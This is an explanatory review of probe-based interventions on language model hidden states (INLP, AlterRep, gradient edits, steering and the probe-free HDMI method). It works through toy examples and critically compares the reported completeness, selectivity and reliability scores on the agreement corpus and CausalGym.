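# Limits of probe-based interventions in language models: the cost of labelling each property, and the gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses

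## Probes, hidden states, and how a probe is used to change a model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or a word's part of speech. Training the probe does not change the language model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. Probing has since become one of the main ways of finding out what neural networks for language encode.

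Researchers soon began using probes to change models as well. If a classifier can locate a property inside a model, it may also show how to adjust the model's internal state to change that property. The adjustment can be an experiment to see whether the output changes, or a way to control the output. In an early example, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes for grammatical number to adjust the internal state of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, as it processed difficult sentences. The network became much more accurate at matching verbs to their subjects.

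Whether probes are a good instrument for changing models is in dispute. Much of the dispute is about geometry, and it needs some definitions.

### Hidden states and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it, mixing in information from the other tokens. A hidden state is the vector for a token after a given layer. Some papers call a hidden state an "activation", "representation" or "embedding". The base version of BERT, which most of the experiments in this section use, has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

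*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example sentence "The key ... on the table". The missing word should be "is", because "key" is singular. BERT learned by filling such gaps using the words on both sides. A model that writes from left to right can use only "The key" when it reaches the gap. Both kinds of model give every token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the gap. Left-to-right models usually compute the logits with a single unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. The logit for "are" is the dot product of the row for "are" with the final hidden state, plus a constant. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

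Only the difference between two logits matters for the choice between "is" and "are". Write u(are) and u(is) for the two rows and h for the final hidden state. Leaving out the constants,

logit(are) − logit(is) = (u(are) − u(is)) · h

At the last layer, the model's weights determine a direction along which a hidden state has to move for "are" to become more likely than "is". Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because the later layers' computation comes between them and the output.

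Suppose a model's hidden states each have only two numbers. Let the final hidden state at the gap be (1, −2), the row for "is" be (1, 0), and the row for "are" be (1, 1). The logit is then 1 for "is" and −1 for "are", so the model writes "The key is".

### A linear probe and its boundary

To build a probe for the subject's number, a researcher collects sentences in which that number is known, runs each one through the model, and saves the hidden state at the gap with the label "singular" or "plural". The researcher then trains a classifier on these pairs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes this procedure as typical. The researcher also keeps some labelled examples out of training to test the classifier.

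The simplest classifier for the job is logistic regression, which is the linear probe that Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, fitted to BERT. It has a weight vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a single number b. It computes the score w·h + b and squeezes it into a probability:

P(plural | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

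Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. (Lasri and colleagues use the formula for the probability of "singular", but the choice of label is arbitrary.) Some of the papers below instead fit a support vector machine, another linear classifier that also yields a w and a b.

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, so the hidden states for which w·h + b = 0 form the probe's boundary between "plural" and "singular". With two numbers per hidden state, the boundary is a line; with 768, it is a flat surface of 767 dimensions. The weight vector w, called the probe direction, is perpendicular to the boundary. Any two points on the boundary, h₁ and h₂, both satisfy the equation, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0, so w is at right angles to every line within the boundary. The shortest way to move a hidden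 state across the boundary is therefore parallel to w. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the same description of "concept activation vectors", a well-known use of this idea outside grammar.

In the invented model, suppose training has produced w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The hidden state (1, −2) then has a score of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.27 and correctly classifies the subject as singular.

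### Why an accurate probe does not show use

Suppose a probe predicts whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and gets 95 per cent of held-out examples right. This accuracy establishes a correlation between hidden states and labels. It does not show that the model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, because the researcher trained the probe separately, on a different objective, and the model's own predictions played no part in the training. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method.

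That correlation can mislead in at least two ways, which Millière distinguishes. One is that the probe may have learned the task itself, by memorising its training set or picking up surface cues. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving probes randomised labels, which a probe can only learn by memorising. Belinkov recounts that nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on the randomised labels as on the real ones, while linear probes showed a wider gap. This is one reason linear probes are popular.

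The other possibility is that the information is present in the hidden state but has no effect on the output. This is harder to rule out by improving the probe. Lasri and colleagues call such an encoding "spurious", and call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it when it predicts. They consider being able to extract a property necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses. They trained linear probes on BERT for six properties, erased each property from the hidden states, and tested how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information did not change word-prediction accuracy, which stayed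 at 94 per cent. A probe could identify fine-grained part of speech with 90 per cent accuracy, but erasing that property reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent.

Erasing part of speech cut BERT's accuracy to 12 per cent, but a good part of that drop came from how much was deleted. The edit removed 585 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 585 random directions already cut accuracy to 56 per cent, so only the further fall from 56 to 12 is evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The null result on phrase starts is also limited, because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, BERT may use phrase boundaries only in layers before the edit. Still, probe accuracy across the six properties had almost no correlation with the harm done by erasing them. Six is a small sample, but if probe accuracy were a good guide to what the model uses, one would expect at least a trend.

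### From reading a property to changing it

This kind of experiment is called causal probing. The researcher trains a probe on the hidden states of some layer, uses it to compute an edited version h′ of a hidden state h, replaces h with h′, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the edit was supposed to make "key" plural and the model now gives "are" more probability than "is", that is evidence that the model was using the subject's grammatical number.

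The edits come in two kinds. A removal intervention deletes the information about a property, so that the hidden state no longer indicates, for example, whether a noun is singular or plural. Erasing phrase-start information from BERT was a removal intervention. A counterfactual intervention switches the property to its other value, so that the hidden state for "key", for example, would indicate plural instead of singular.

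After a counterfactual edit, an experimenter can predict that the model should prefer "are", and can compare the edited state with the one for a real sentence, "The keys are on the table", which it should match. Removing number leaves no real sentence for comparison. As Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, English has no nouns without grammatical number, so nobody can say what the hidden state for one should look like.

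### Projecting the direction out: INLP

The standard removal method is Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts with an ordinary linear probe. Any hidden state splits into a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to w, and the probe's score depends on the first part alone. INLP subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

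Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. After the subtraction, w·h′ is zero for every hidden state, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. The set of vectors for which w·h = 0 is called the null space of w, hence the name. When b is zero, the null space is also the probe's boundary, so the subtraction moves each hidden state to the nearest point on that boundary.

One round of projection is rarely enough, because many directions in a space of several hundred dimensions can carry some trace of the same property. A new probe trained on the projected states will often still do better than guessing. INLP therefore trains a new probe, projects out its direction as well, and repeats both steps until no linear probe can do better than always predicting the most common label. Each direction it finds is at right angles to the earlier ones. The result is a single matrix that performs all the projections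 together.

The number of rounds needed depends on the property. In their main demonstration, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe, an older system that assigns each word a single fixed vector. At the start, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85 per cent of the time, because INLP is designed to remove only what a linear classifier can find.

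The researcher thus trains a series of probes for one property. The same labels can be used in every round, but every training example needs one. The GloVe experiment used 7,500 words from each of three groups (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), and Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 labelled tokens from existing annotated collections.

### Crossing the boundary: AlterRep

AlterRep turns the same probes to counterfactual use. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, begin by running INLP, but they keep the directions it finds. They split a hidden state into h_N, the part that survives all the projections, and one component along each probe direction. Where a component points to the wrong side of its probe's boundary, they flip its sign. Components already on the desired side keep theirs. To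 move a state to the positive side of every probe w₁, w₂ and so on, the recipe comes to

h′ = h_N + α · Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖²

With α = 1, flipping a component reflects the state across the boundary, leaving it the same distance away on the other side. A larger α pushes it further. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, and report similar trends for other settings.

Their experiment changed whether the model's hidden state marked the blank as inside a relative clause, rather than changing the subject's number directly. In "The skater the officers love ... happy", the verb should agree with "skater", because the blank is outside the clause "the officers love". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, then editing the hidden state to mark the blank as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers". Edits had this effect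 only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer. An accurate probe in an early or late layer would therefore have suggested that the boundary information there affects agreement, which it does not appear to do.

AlterRep needs the same labels as INLP, and here they marked whether each word was inside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, 4,800 for each of five types of relative clause and two kinds of control sentence. They put every verb in the past tense, where English mostly does not mark number, so that the probes could not pick up verb agreement by accident. Whoever builds such a dataset must know in advance which confusions to guard against.

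### Following the probe's gradient: FGSM and PGD

INLP and AlterRep both assume that a property lies along straight directions. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks to edit properties that a model might encode in some other way. In an adversarial attack, an attacker alters an input very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Davies and colleagues used the probe as the classifier and the hidden state as the input.

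The probe can be any differentiable classifier. Davies and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers. To edit a state, one sets the desired label z′ ("plural") and computes the probe's loss L, which is large when the probe gives that label a low probability. The gradient of L with respect to h then indicates, for each number in the hidden state, whether raising it or lowering it would reduce the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step on that information:

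h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L)

Every coordinate moves by the same small amount ε, up or down. (Davies and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, but they describe a step that lowers the loss, which needs a minus sign.) Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its starting value. Davies and colleagues chose 40 steps of size ε/10. People usually call the permitted region a ball, although limiting each coordinate separately makes it a cube.

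The method can disturb properties other than the one it targets, and the limit ε is there to contain that damage. With a flexible probe, many changes to the hidden state can lower the loss while having little to do with the property. Davies and colleagues used ε = 0.1. They found that even random changes to the hidden state did considerable harm at 0.3, while hardly any predictions changed at values below 0.1.

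Their study covered 14 relations between words, such as "is a kind of" and "is part of", and needed a labelled set and a probe for each. For "A laser is a ... which creates coherent light", the positive example was the hidden state at the gap joined to the hidden state of the right answer, "device". The negative example used a wrong answer from another sentence in the same set instead. Nobody had to annotate by hand, but only because the labels came from an existing collection of fill-in-the-gap questions with answers.

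### Adding the direction during generation: steering

The simplest edit of all is to add the probe direction to the hidden state and let the model go on writing:

h′ = h + c·w

This is a form of steering, which means adding a vector to hidden states during generation to change a model's behaviour. The number c sets the strength, and a negative c reverses the direction. Each addition changes the probe's score by c‖w‖². An experimenter can add the vector at one token or at every token the model produces. AlterRep adjusts the size of its push to each hidden state's starting position, whereas this form of steering pushes every state by the same amount, including those already well on the desired side.

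The probe is linear and needs labelled examples of the property. For politeness, these are texts that someone has marked as polite or impolite. The steering vector can also be computed without a probe. A common alternative is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of examples with the property minus the average of examples without it. This also requires labelled examples. Khorasani and colleagues describe an earlier related system, Plug and Play Language Models, from 2019. It used the gradient of a separate attribute classifier to shift hidden states towards a topic as the model generated text, with a penalty to limit how far the text drifted from the model's normal output.

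### What the edits do to the invented model

We can try all of these by hand on the two-number model from earlier. Its hidden state was (1, −2), the probe direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the direction that determines the verb, u(are) − u(is), was (0, 1).

| Edit | Hidden state | Probe's probability of "plural" | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | 0.27 | −2 |
| One projection, as in INLP | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.50 | −1.2 |
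| AlterRep, α = 1 | (2.2, −0.4) | 0.73 | −0.4 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (4, 2) | 0.98 | +2 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 1 | (2, −1) | 0.60 | −1 |
| Steering, c = 3 | (2.8, 0.4) | 0.88 | +0.4 |

(FGSM and PGD share a row because they end at the same point when the probe is linear. They part company only when the gradient changes direction along the way.)

In the rows for the mirror image with α = 1 and the gradient step, the hidden state has crossed the probe's boundary and the probe classifies the subject as plural, yet the model still writes "The key is". The probe direction and the verb direction are only about 37 degrees apart here, and a larger push eventually produces "are". But it also moves the hidden state far along the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the choice between the two verbs and which a real model might need for something else. Canby and colleagues score edits to real models on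 how fully the target property changed and how little else did.

These numbers are invented, so they can't show how far apart the two directions are in real models, but they make critics' concerns about these methods easier to understand. Khorasani and colleagues raise two objections. First, every new property requires its own labelled examples and its own probe. Second, the boundary a probe learns may not match the way the model encodes and uses the property when it produces the next token.

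## The view that interventions should use the model's own output instead of a probe

Both objections arise because a researcher fits a probe to labels instead of to the model's own predictions. Khorasani and colleagues think the probe is unnecessary. The unembedding matrix already turns hidden states into predictions, and anyone with access to the weights can use this matrix to calculate which change to a hidden state would replace one prediction with another.

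There is independent evidence that what a probe detects can differ from what the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that regression probes fitted without a penalty on large weights could decode a feature, but steering along them barely changed the model's output. A suitable penalty largely fixed this.

Khorasani and colleagues themselves describe the mismatch as a risk, but they do not measure it by comparing a probe's direction with the model's. They did find that a probe's faults carry over to the edits that rely on it. On some tasks with a small model, the accuracy of the probes they trained for editing fell to about 70 per cent, and the edits became unstable until they trained the probes on more data.

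### Computing the edit from two tokens

They call their alternative Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention, or HDMI. It starts from a pair of tokens. In "The key ... on the table", the source token is "is", which the model prefers, and the target token is "are", which it ought to prefer if the subject were plural. The margin is the target's logit minus the source's. At the final layer this is the difference we met earlier:

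m(h) = logit(are) − logit(is) = (u(are) − u(is)) · h + constant

When the margin is above zero, the model ranks "are" above "is". The gradient of m lists how fast m grows with each number in h, and for a dot product those rates are simply the numbers that multiply h:

∇m = u(are) − u(is)

At the final layer, then, computing the direction means subtracting one row of the unembedding matrix from another. (Both models in the experiments below normalise the last layer's output before they multiply it by this matrix, and the formula applies to the normalised vector.) HDMI moves the hidden state along the gradient in K steps of size α:

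h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ + α∇m

The edited state then replaces the original at that layer and position, and the model's weights don't change. Khorasani and colleagues list a single setting for all their tasks, α = 1 and K = 30.

The gradient at the final layer does not depend on h, so all thirty steps add the same vector, and the result is h + 30(u(are) − u(is)). At this layer the edit varies only with the choice of tokens, although Khorasani and colleagues describe it as specific to each instance. Every sentence in which "are" should replace "is" gets the same vector. HDMI at the final layer is in effect steering, with a vector from the unembedding matrix instead of from a probe.

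Earlier layers need more work, since several layers of computation separate the hidden state from the logits. There the gradient is

∇m = Jᵀ(e(are) − e(is))

where e(are) is a vector with a one in the position for "are" and zeros elsewhere, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how a small change in the hidden state changes each logit. A single backward pass through the model gives the product without anyone having to write out the matrix. The gradient now differs from sentence to sentence and changes as the state moves, so one has to recompute it at every step.

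In the invented model from the previous section, the rows were (1, 0) for "is" and (1, 1) for "are", so the gradient of the margin is (0, 1). Three HDMI steps with α = 1 move the hidden state from (1, −2) to (1, 1) and raise the margin from −2 to +1, so the model outputs "are". Steering along the probe direction with c = 3 also moved the state three units, but it raised the margin by only 2.4. It also increased the first coordinate from 1 to 2.8, which HDMI does not change.

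Often more than one token would do. If the subject is plural, "were" is as good as "are". For such cases Khorasani and colleagues add up the logits of all the acceptable target tokens and subtract the sum for all the source tokens. The gradient at the final layer is again a matter of adding and subtracting rows:

∇m = u(are) + u(were) − u(is) − u(was)

The target and source sets should be the same size. With three targets and one source, an edit that raised every logit by the same amount would increase this objective without changing the model's preferences. Averaging the logits instead of summing them would avoid the problem. The scores below all come from single pairs of tokens, so how well the objective works for larger sets is an open question.

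### Why the source token's logit matters too

One could also raise the logit for "are" and ignore "is". Theorem 4.1 in the paper shows how this would affect the margin between the two logits at the final layer. Let d = u(target) − u(source). Among edits δ of length at most ε, δ = εd/‖d‖ raises the margin most, by ε‖d‖. The edit of the same length that raises the target's logit most is εu(target)/‖u(target)‖, which changes the margin by ε‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and u(target).

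Because the logits are linear in h, adding δ changes the margin by exactly d·δ. For a δ of fixed length, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as d.

Two pairs of rows in two dimensions, with a step of length 1, show how much can go wrong.

| Target row, source row | Step | Target logit | Source logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1) | Along the margin | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
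| (3, 1), (3, −1) | Target only | +3.16 | +2.53 | +0.63 |
| (1, 0.5), (2, 0) | Along the margin | −0.67 | −1.79 | +1.12 |
| (1, 0.5), (2, 0) | Target only | +1.12 | +1.79 | −0.67 |

When the tokens' rows are (3, 1) and (3, −1), they share a large first component. The target-only step is mostly along that component, so it raises both logits and hardly affects the choice between them. A step of the same length along the margin moves only along the second coordinate and increases the margin more than three times as much.

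With a target row of (1, 0.5) and a source row of (2, 0), the target-only step raises the target's logit but raises the source's logit more, so the source's lead grows. Here θ is about 127 degrees, so its cosine is negative.

The same pair of rows shows a weakness in the margin objective. The step along the margin lowers the target's logit by 0.67 and succeeds only because the source's logit falls further, so a third token could overtake both. Khorasani and colleagues write that maximising the margin raises the target's probability. This is usually a fair expectation, but the theorem guarantees only that the target's logit rises relative to the source's.

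They also tested the simpler objective on real sentences, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a corpus for subject-verb agreement. Dropping the source token cut reliability from 0.872 to 0.776. Reliability combines how fully an edit changes the subject's grammatical number with how little it disturbs another property. All of the loss came from less complete changes to the subject's number (0.74, down from 0.94), while the effect on the other property was about the same.

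The proof also covers a step along a probe direction w, which raises the margin by ε‖d‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and d. So at the final layer, no probe direction is better than the margin gradient for changing the model's choice between two given tokens. This is nearly true by definition, because HDMI is designed to raise the margin. Experiments are needed to determine whether the edit also changes the hidden state's grammatical number and leaves everything else unchanged.

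### Editing a passage with lookahead

HDMI as described changes one word. Khorasani and colleagues also built a lookahead version, LA-HDMI, for editing a word in a longer text and having the words before it adapt. A model that works from left to right generates those earlier words before it reaches the edit. LA-HDMI therefore adds up the margins at the edited positions within a set number of future steps and uses the gradient of the sum to adjust the current hidden state.

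A gradient cannot pass through the choice of a single token, because that choice is all or nothing. To compute a gradient, LA-HDMI replaces the chosen token with an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Such averages are unlike the model's training inputs, and feeding them in directly soon makes its text incoherent. Khorasani and colleagues therefore sharpen the probabilities until nearly all the weight falls on one token, which keeps the text close to normal generation, and use the smoother average only to compute the gradient.

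In one example from Khorasani and colleagues, the user changes "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", and the model produces "Today, we were upset and left the room". In another, the user changes "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy taking his own bag. The model keeps "the boy" as the subject and then continues with "She", because the signal had faded by the time it reached the subject, several words before the edit. These examples are hand-picked and come without scores for whole edited passages. Khorasani and colleagues point out that there is no standard dataset for the task.

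### Results on the agreement corpus

The main comparison tests HDMI against AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, a model from the research group EleutherAI with about a hundredth as many parameters. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg assembled the agreement corpus in 2016, and it contains more than a million English sentences from Wikipedia. Each test sentence stops just before the verb, and the data include both forms of that verb, such as "locks" and "lock". The goal is to change the grammatical number of the subject while preserving the number of a nearby noun that is not the subject, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

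Khorasani and colleagues used Canby and colleagues' scoring system, which relies on two separately trained classifiers called validation probes. One measures completeness, which is whether the edited state now indicates the new number. The other measures selectivity, which is whether the reading for the nearby noun stayed the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. They split the data into three parts: one for training the probes that AlterRep, FGSM and PGD need and for tuning all the methods, one for the validation probes, and one for the final test.

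| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(For PGD on Pythia, a table in the paper's appendix has 0.47 instead of 0.61. Its three figures are identical to those for Llama, so this is probably a copying error.)

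HDMI has the best reliability on both models, by a wide margin on Pythia. AlterRep changes the subject's number slightly more completely than HDMI does, but it is less reliable because it also disturbs the other noun's number, as one would expect from a direction that is somewhat off.

FGSM and PGD also have low completeness. Both methods compute an edit to satisfy one probe for number, but a second probe for the same property, trained on other sentences, often doesn't detect the change. This fits the complaint that a probe's boundary is partly an artifact of the probe. A poor choice of step size could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

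The argument for HDMI is that a probe's boundary may not match the model's, yet Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI only with validation probes, not by what the model goes on to write. This makes its completeness score of 0.94 more impressive, since HDMI reached it without using a probe for number. But thirty steps is a long way. If the validation probe is linear with weight vector w, thirty steps along d change its score by 30 w·d, and a long enough push will move the state across the boundary whenever w and d are less than 90 degrees apart. High completeness therefore shows that the two directions point roughly the same way, but not how closely they agree.

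### Results on CausalGym

The other test sentences come from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. It has 29 suites of sentence pairs, each covering one grammatical phenomenon. The sentences in a pair differ in a single feature and call for different next words. For example, "John walked because" calls for "he", and "Jane walked because" calls for "she". Khorasani and colleagues report scores for twelve of the suites.

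On Pythia-70M, HDMI had the highest reliability in eight of the twelve suites and tied for the highest in three. FGSM and PGD scored slightly higher than HDMI only in filler_gap_pp. The probe-based methods were inconsistent on this model. FGSM scored 0.26 and 0.23 in the two suites on subordinate clauses, where HDMI scored 1.00 and 0.85.

The results on Llama were much less one-sided. HDMI was the sole leader in three suites, tied in four, and lost to at least one probe-based method in five. AlterRep led in filler_gap_pp, with a reliability of 0.77. The table shows reliability in the other four suites that HDMI lost. In each example, the first bracket contains the feature that varies, and the second contains the correct next word for each version.

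| Suite | Example | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleft | What the young man [did/ate] was [make/for] | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| gss_subord_pp | [While the/The] lawyers ... studied the book ... [,/.] | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| filler_gap_hierarchy | ... the brother said [that/who] the friend trusted [the/was] | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| filler_gap_subj | I know [that/who] the uncle ... in front of [him/.] | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

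HDMI had perfect completeness in all four of these suites, so it lost only on selectivity, which fell to 0.47 in filler_gap_subj. A likely reason is that HDMI doesn't limit how far it moves the state, even though Theorem 4.1 assumes a maximum edit length. FGSM and PGD, by contrast, keep every coordinate within a fixed distance of its starting value.

On Llama, compared with FGSM alone, HDMI did better in four suites, worse in four and equally well in four. The statement by Khorasani and colleagues that HDMI "consistently achieves higher reliability than prior methods" is therefore too strong for Llama. It would be fairer to say that HDMI fails less badly, since FGSM's reliability on Llama fell as low as 0.10, in filler_gap_pp.

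The selectivity scores should be read with caution. For CausalGym, the property that an edit should leave unchanged is the most recent preposition in the last twelve tokens, sorted into five classes including "none". In four of the suites, the sentences appear to contain no preposition, as in "John walked because", and every method has a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both models. A validation probe trained on only one class will presumably predict that class however the hidden state is edited. If so, these suites measure only completeness. HDMI tied for first place on Llama in these same four suites.

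Some of Khorasani and colleagues' settings may have made the probe-based methods less effective. For AlterRep, they tried only α = 0.1 and 0.5. AlterRep's inventors used α = 4, and in their formula any value below 1 leaves the state closer to the boundary than it was before. If α has the same meaning in Khorasani and colleagues' code, that could explain why AlterRep's completeness was only about one half in six of the Pythia suites. For FGSM and PGD, they tried limits of 0.5, 1 and 10 on the change to each coordinate. Davies and colleagues had used 0.1, although for BERT, whose hidden states may differ in scale.

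HDMI's perfect reliability scores of 1.00 on Pythia in filler_gap_hierarchy and filler_gap_subj show only that a validation probe detected the change made by the intervention. According to Arora and colleagues, Pythia-70M itself picks the right continuation in these suites only 55 and 64 per cent of the time, respectively, when guessing would give 50. A model that can barely do the task is not making much use of the feature when it chooses the next word.

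### Where the method applies

Khorasani and colleagues name two limitations: the method is sensitive to its settings, and the lookahead gradients weaken with distance. A more basic restriction is that the margin is defined by a source token and a target token, which someone must name before HDMI can start. The property therefore has to show up in the next word, in a form known beforehand. Subject number and pronoun gender do this in English, but politeness can take countless forms spread over a whole reply, so no short list of tokens can represent it. All the scored tests use properties that a token pair can capture, and the data supplies both tokens. Token pairs are also a form of supervision, though they usually take less work to produce than thousands of labelled sentences.

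The choice of layer also matters. The experiments intervene at the final layer by default, and Khorasani and colleagues leave better ways of choosing a layer to future work. HDMI's gradient is exact at the final layer, so this is the best case for HDMI, but it may be a poor one for FGSM and PGD. Canby and colleagues found that in BERT, linear edits such as AlterRep were more reliable in later layers, while nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers.

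By the final layer, only the multiplication by the unembedding matrix remains, so a large enough push along u(are) − u(is) will put "are" above "is" whether or not the model kept track of the subject's number. To learn how a model uses number, one has to edit the hidden state while there are still layers left to process it. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues found an effect of clause boundaries on verb agreement only in BERT's middle layers, so an experiment confined to the last layer would have missed it.

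## The view that probe-based interventions work

Researchers can train a probe on the hidden states of any layer without using the model's outputs. Unlike HDMI, a probe doesn't require the property to show up in a short list of known words.

Defenders see probes mainly as a way of testing hypotheses. Davies and colleagues use them to measure a model's competence at a task. A researcher first writes down which properties ought to determine the answer. In English, for example, a verb should agree in number with its subject, not with another nearby noun. The researcher then edits each property separately in the model's hidden state. A competent model changes the verb's form when the edit alters the subject's number, and keeps it when the edit alters the other noun's. The competence score is the average agreement, over many such edits, between the model's predictions and those implied by the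 researcher's account of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same reasoning in their experiment on relative clauses.

Probes also don't need matched inputs, because they can learn from ordinary sentences that someone has labelled. Some rival methods learn to copy part of a hidden state from one sentence into another. Canby and colleagues point out that these methods train on minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, such as "the boy with the keys" and "the boys with the keys". Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number but much harder for a property like sentiment, because changing the sentiment usually means rewriting much of the sentence.

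Gradient-based edits also work with nonlinear probes, so Davies and colleagues suggest making the same edit with a linear probe and with several nonlinear ones. If the linear probe's edits affect the output about as much as the others', this is evidence that the model encodes the property linearly.

All of this is worth little if the edits miss their target or damage something else on the way.

### Scoring an edit

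Canby and colleagues therefore score the edit itself, before asking what it does to the output. They use validation probes, which give a probability for each value of a property. To compare the probabilities before and after an edit, they use the total variation distance:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

For a property with two values, this is just the change in the probability of "plural". The completeness of a counterfactual edit is

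c = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

where P_goal gives the new value a probability of 1. With two values, c equals the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. For a removal, the goal is an even split over all k values, and the formula becomes

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, P_even)

The extra factor makes the scale run from 0 to 1, since no distribution can be further than (k − 1)/k from an even split.

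Selectivity concerns a property that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Writing Q for the validation probe's probabilities for that property,

s = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before) / m, where m = 1 − min Q_before

Here m is the largest shift possible from that starting point. (Canby and colleagues write m as the larger of two terms, but the other term can never exceed this one.) If C and S are the averages of c and s over all test sentences, reliability is their harmonic mean:

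R = 2CS / (C + S)

In an invented example, an edit is meant to make "boy" plural in "the boy with the keys". The validation probe's probability that the subject is plural rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. The probability that the other noun, "keys", is plural falls from 0.80 to 0.60. This is a shift of 0.20 out of a possible 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. Reliability is then 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65, or 0.82.

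The harmonic mean is used so that an edit scores well only if both its completeness and its selectivity are high. Doing nothing would score 0.05 on completeness and 1 on selectivity. The ordinary average of these is 0.53, but the harmonic mean is 0.10.

### Six methods on BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these scores to BERT, using the agreement corpus that Khorasani and colleagues later used for Llama and Pythia. They used 40 per cent of the sentences to train the probes that make the edits, another 40 per cent to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20 per cent for testing. In ordinary text, the subject's number and the other noun's number are correlated, so a probe for one may partly detect the other. They discarded sentences from the validation probes' data until the correlation was gone, but left it in the editing probes' data because researchers often can't remove it in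 practice.

The six methods were INLP, AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, plus two new ones. RLACE is a removal method that looks for a small set of directions whose deletion leaves even the best linear classifier doing badly. AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks, and like FGSM and PGD it works here on a nonlinear probe. Every method has a setting that controls how strong the edit is. These are the final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting:

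| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

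AlterRep did best with α = 0.1, one of the two values Khorasani and colleagues tried, so their small values may not have put it at a disadvantage. The formula Canby and colleagues give omits the division by ‖w‖², which probably puts α on a different scale from the one AlterRep's inventors used.

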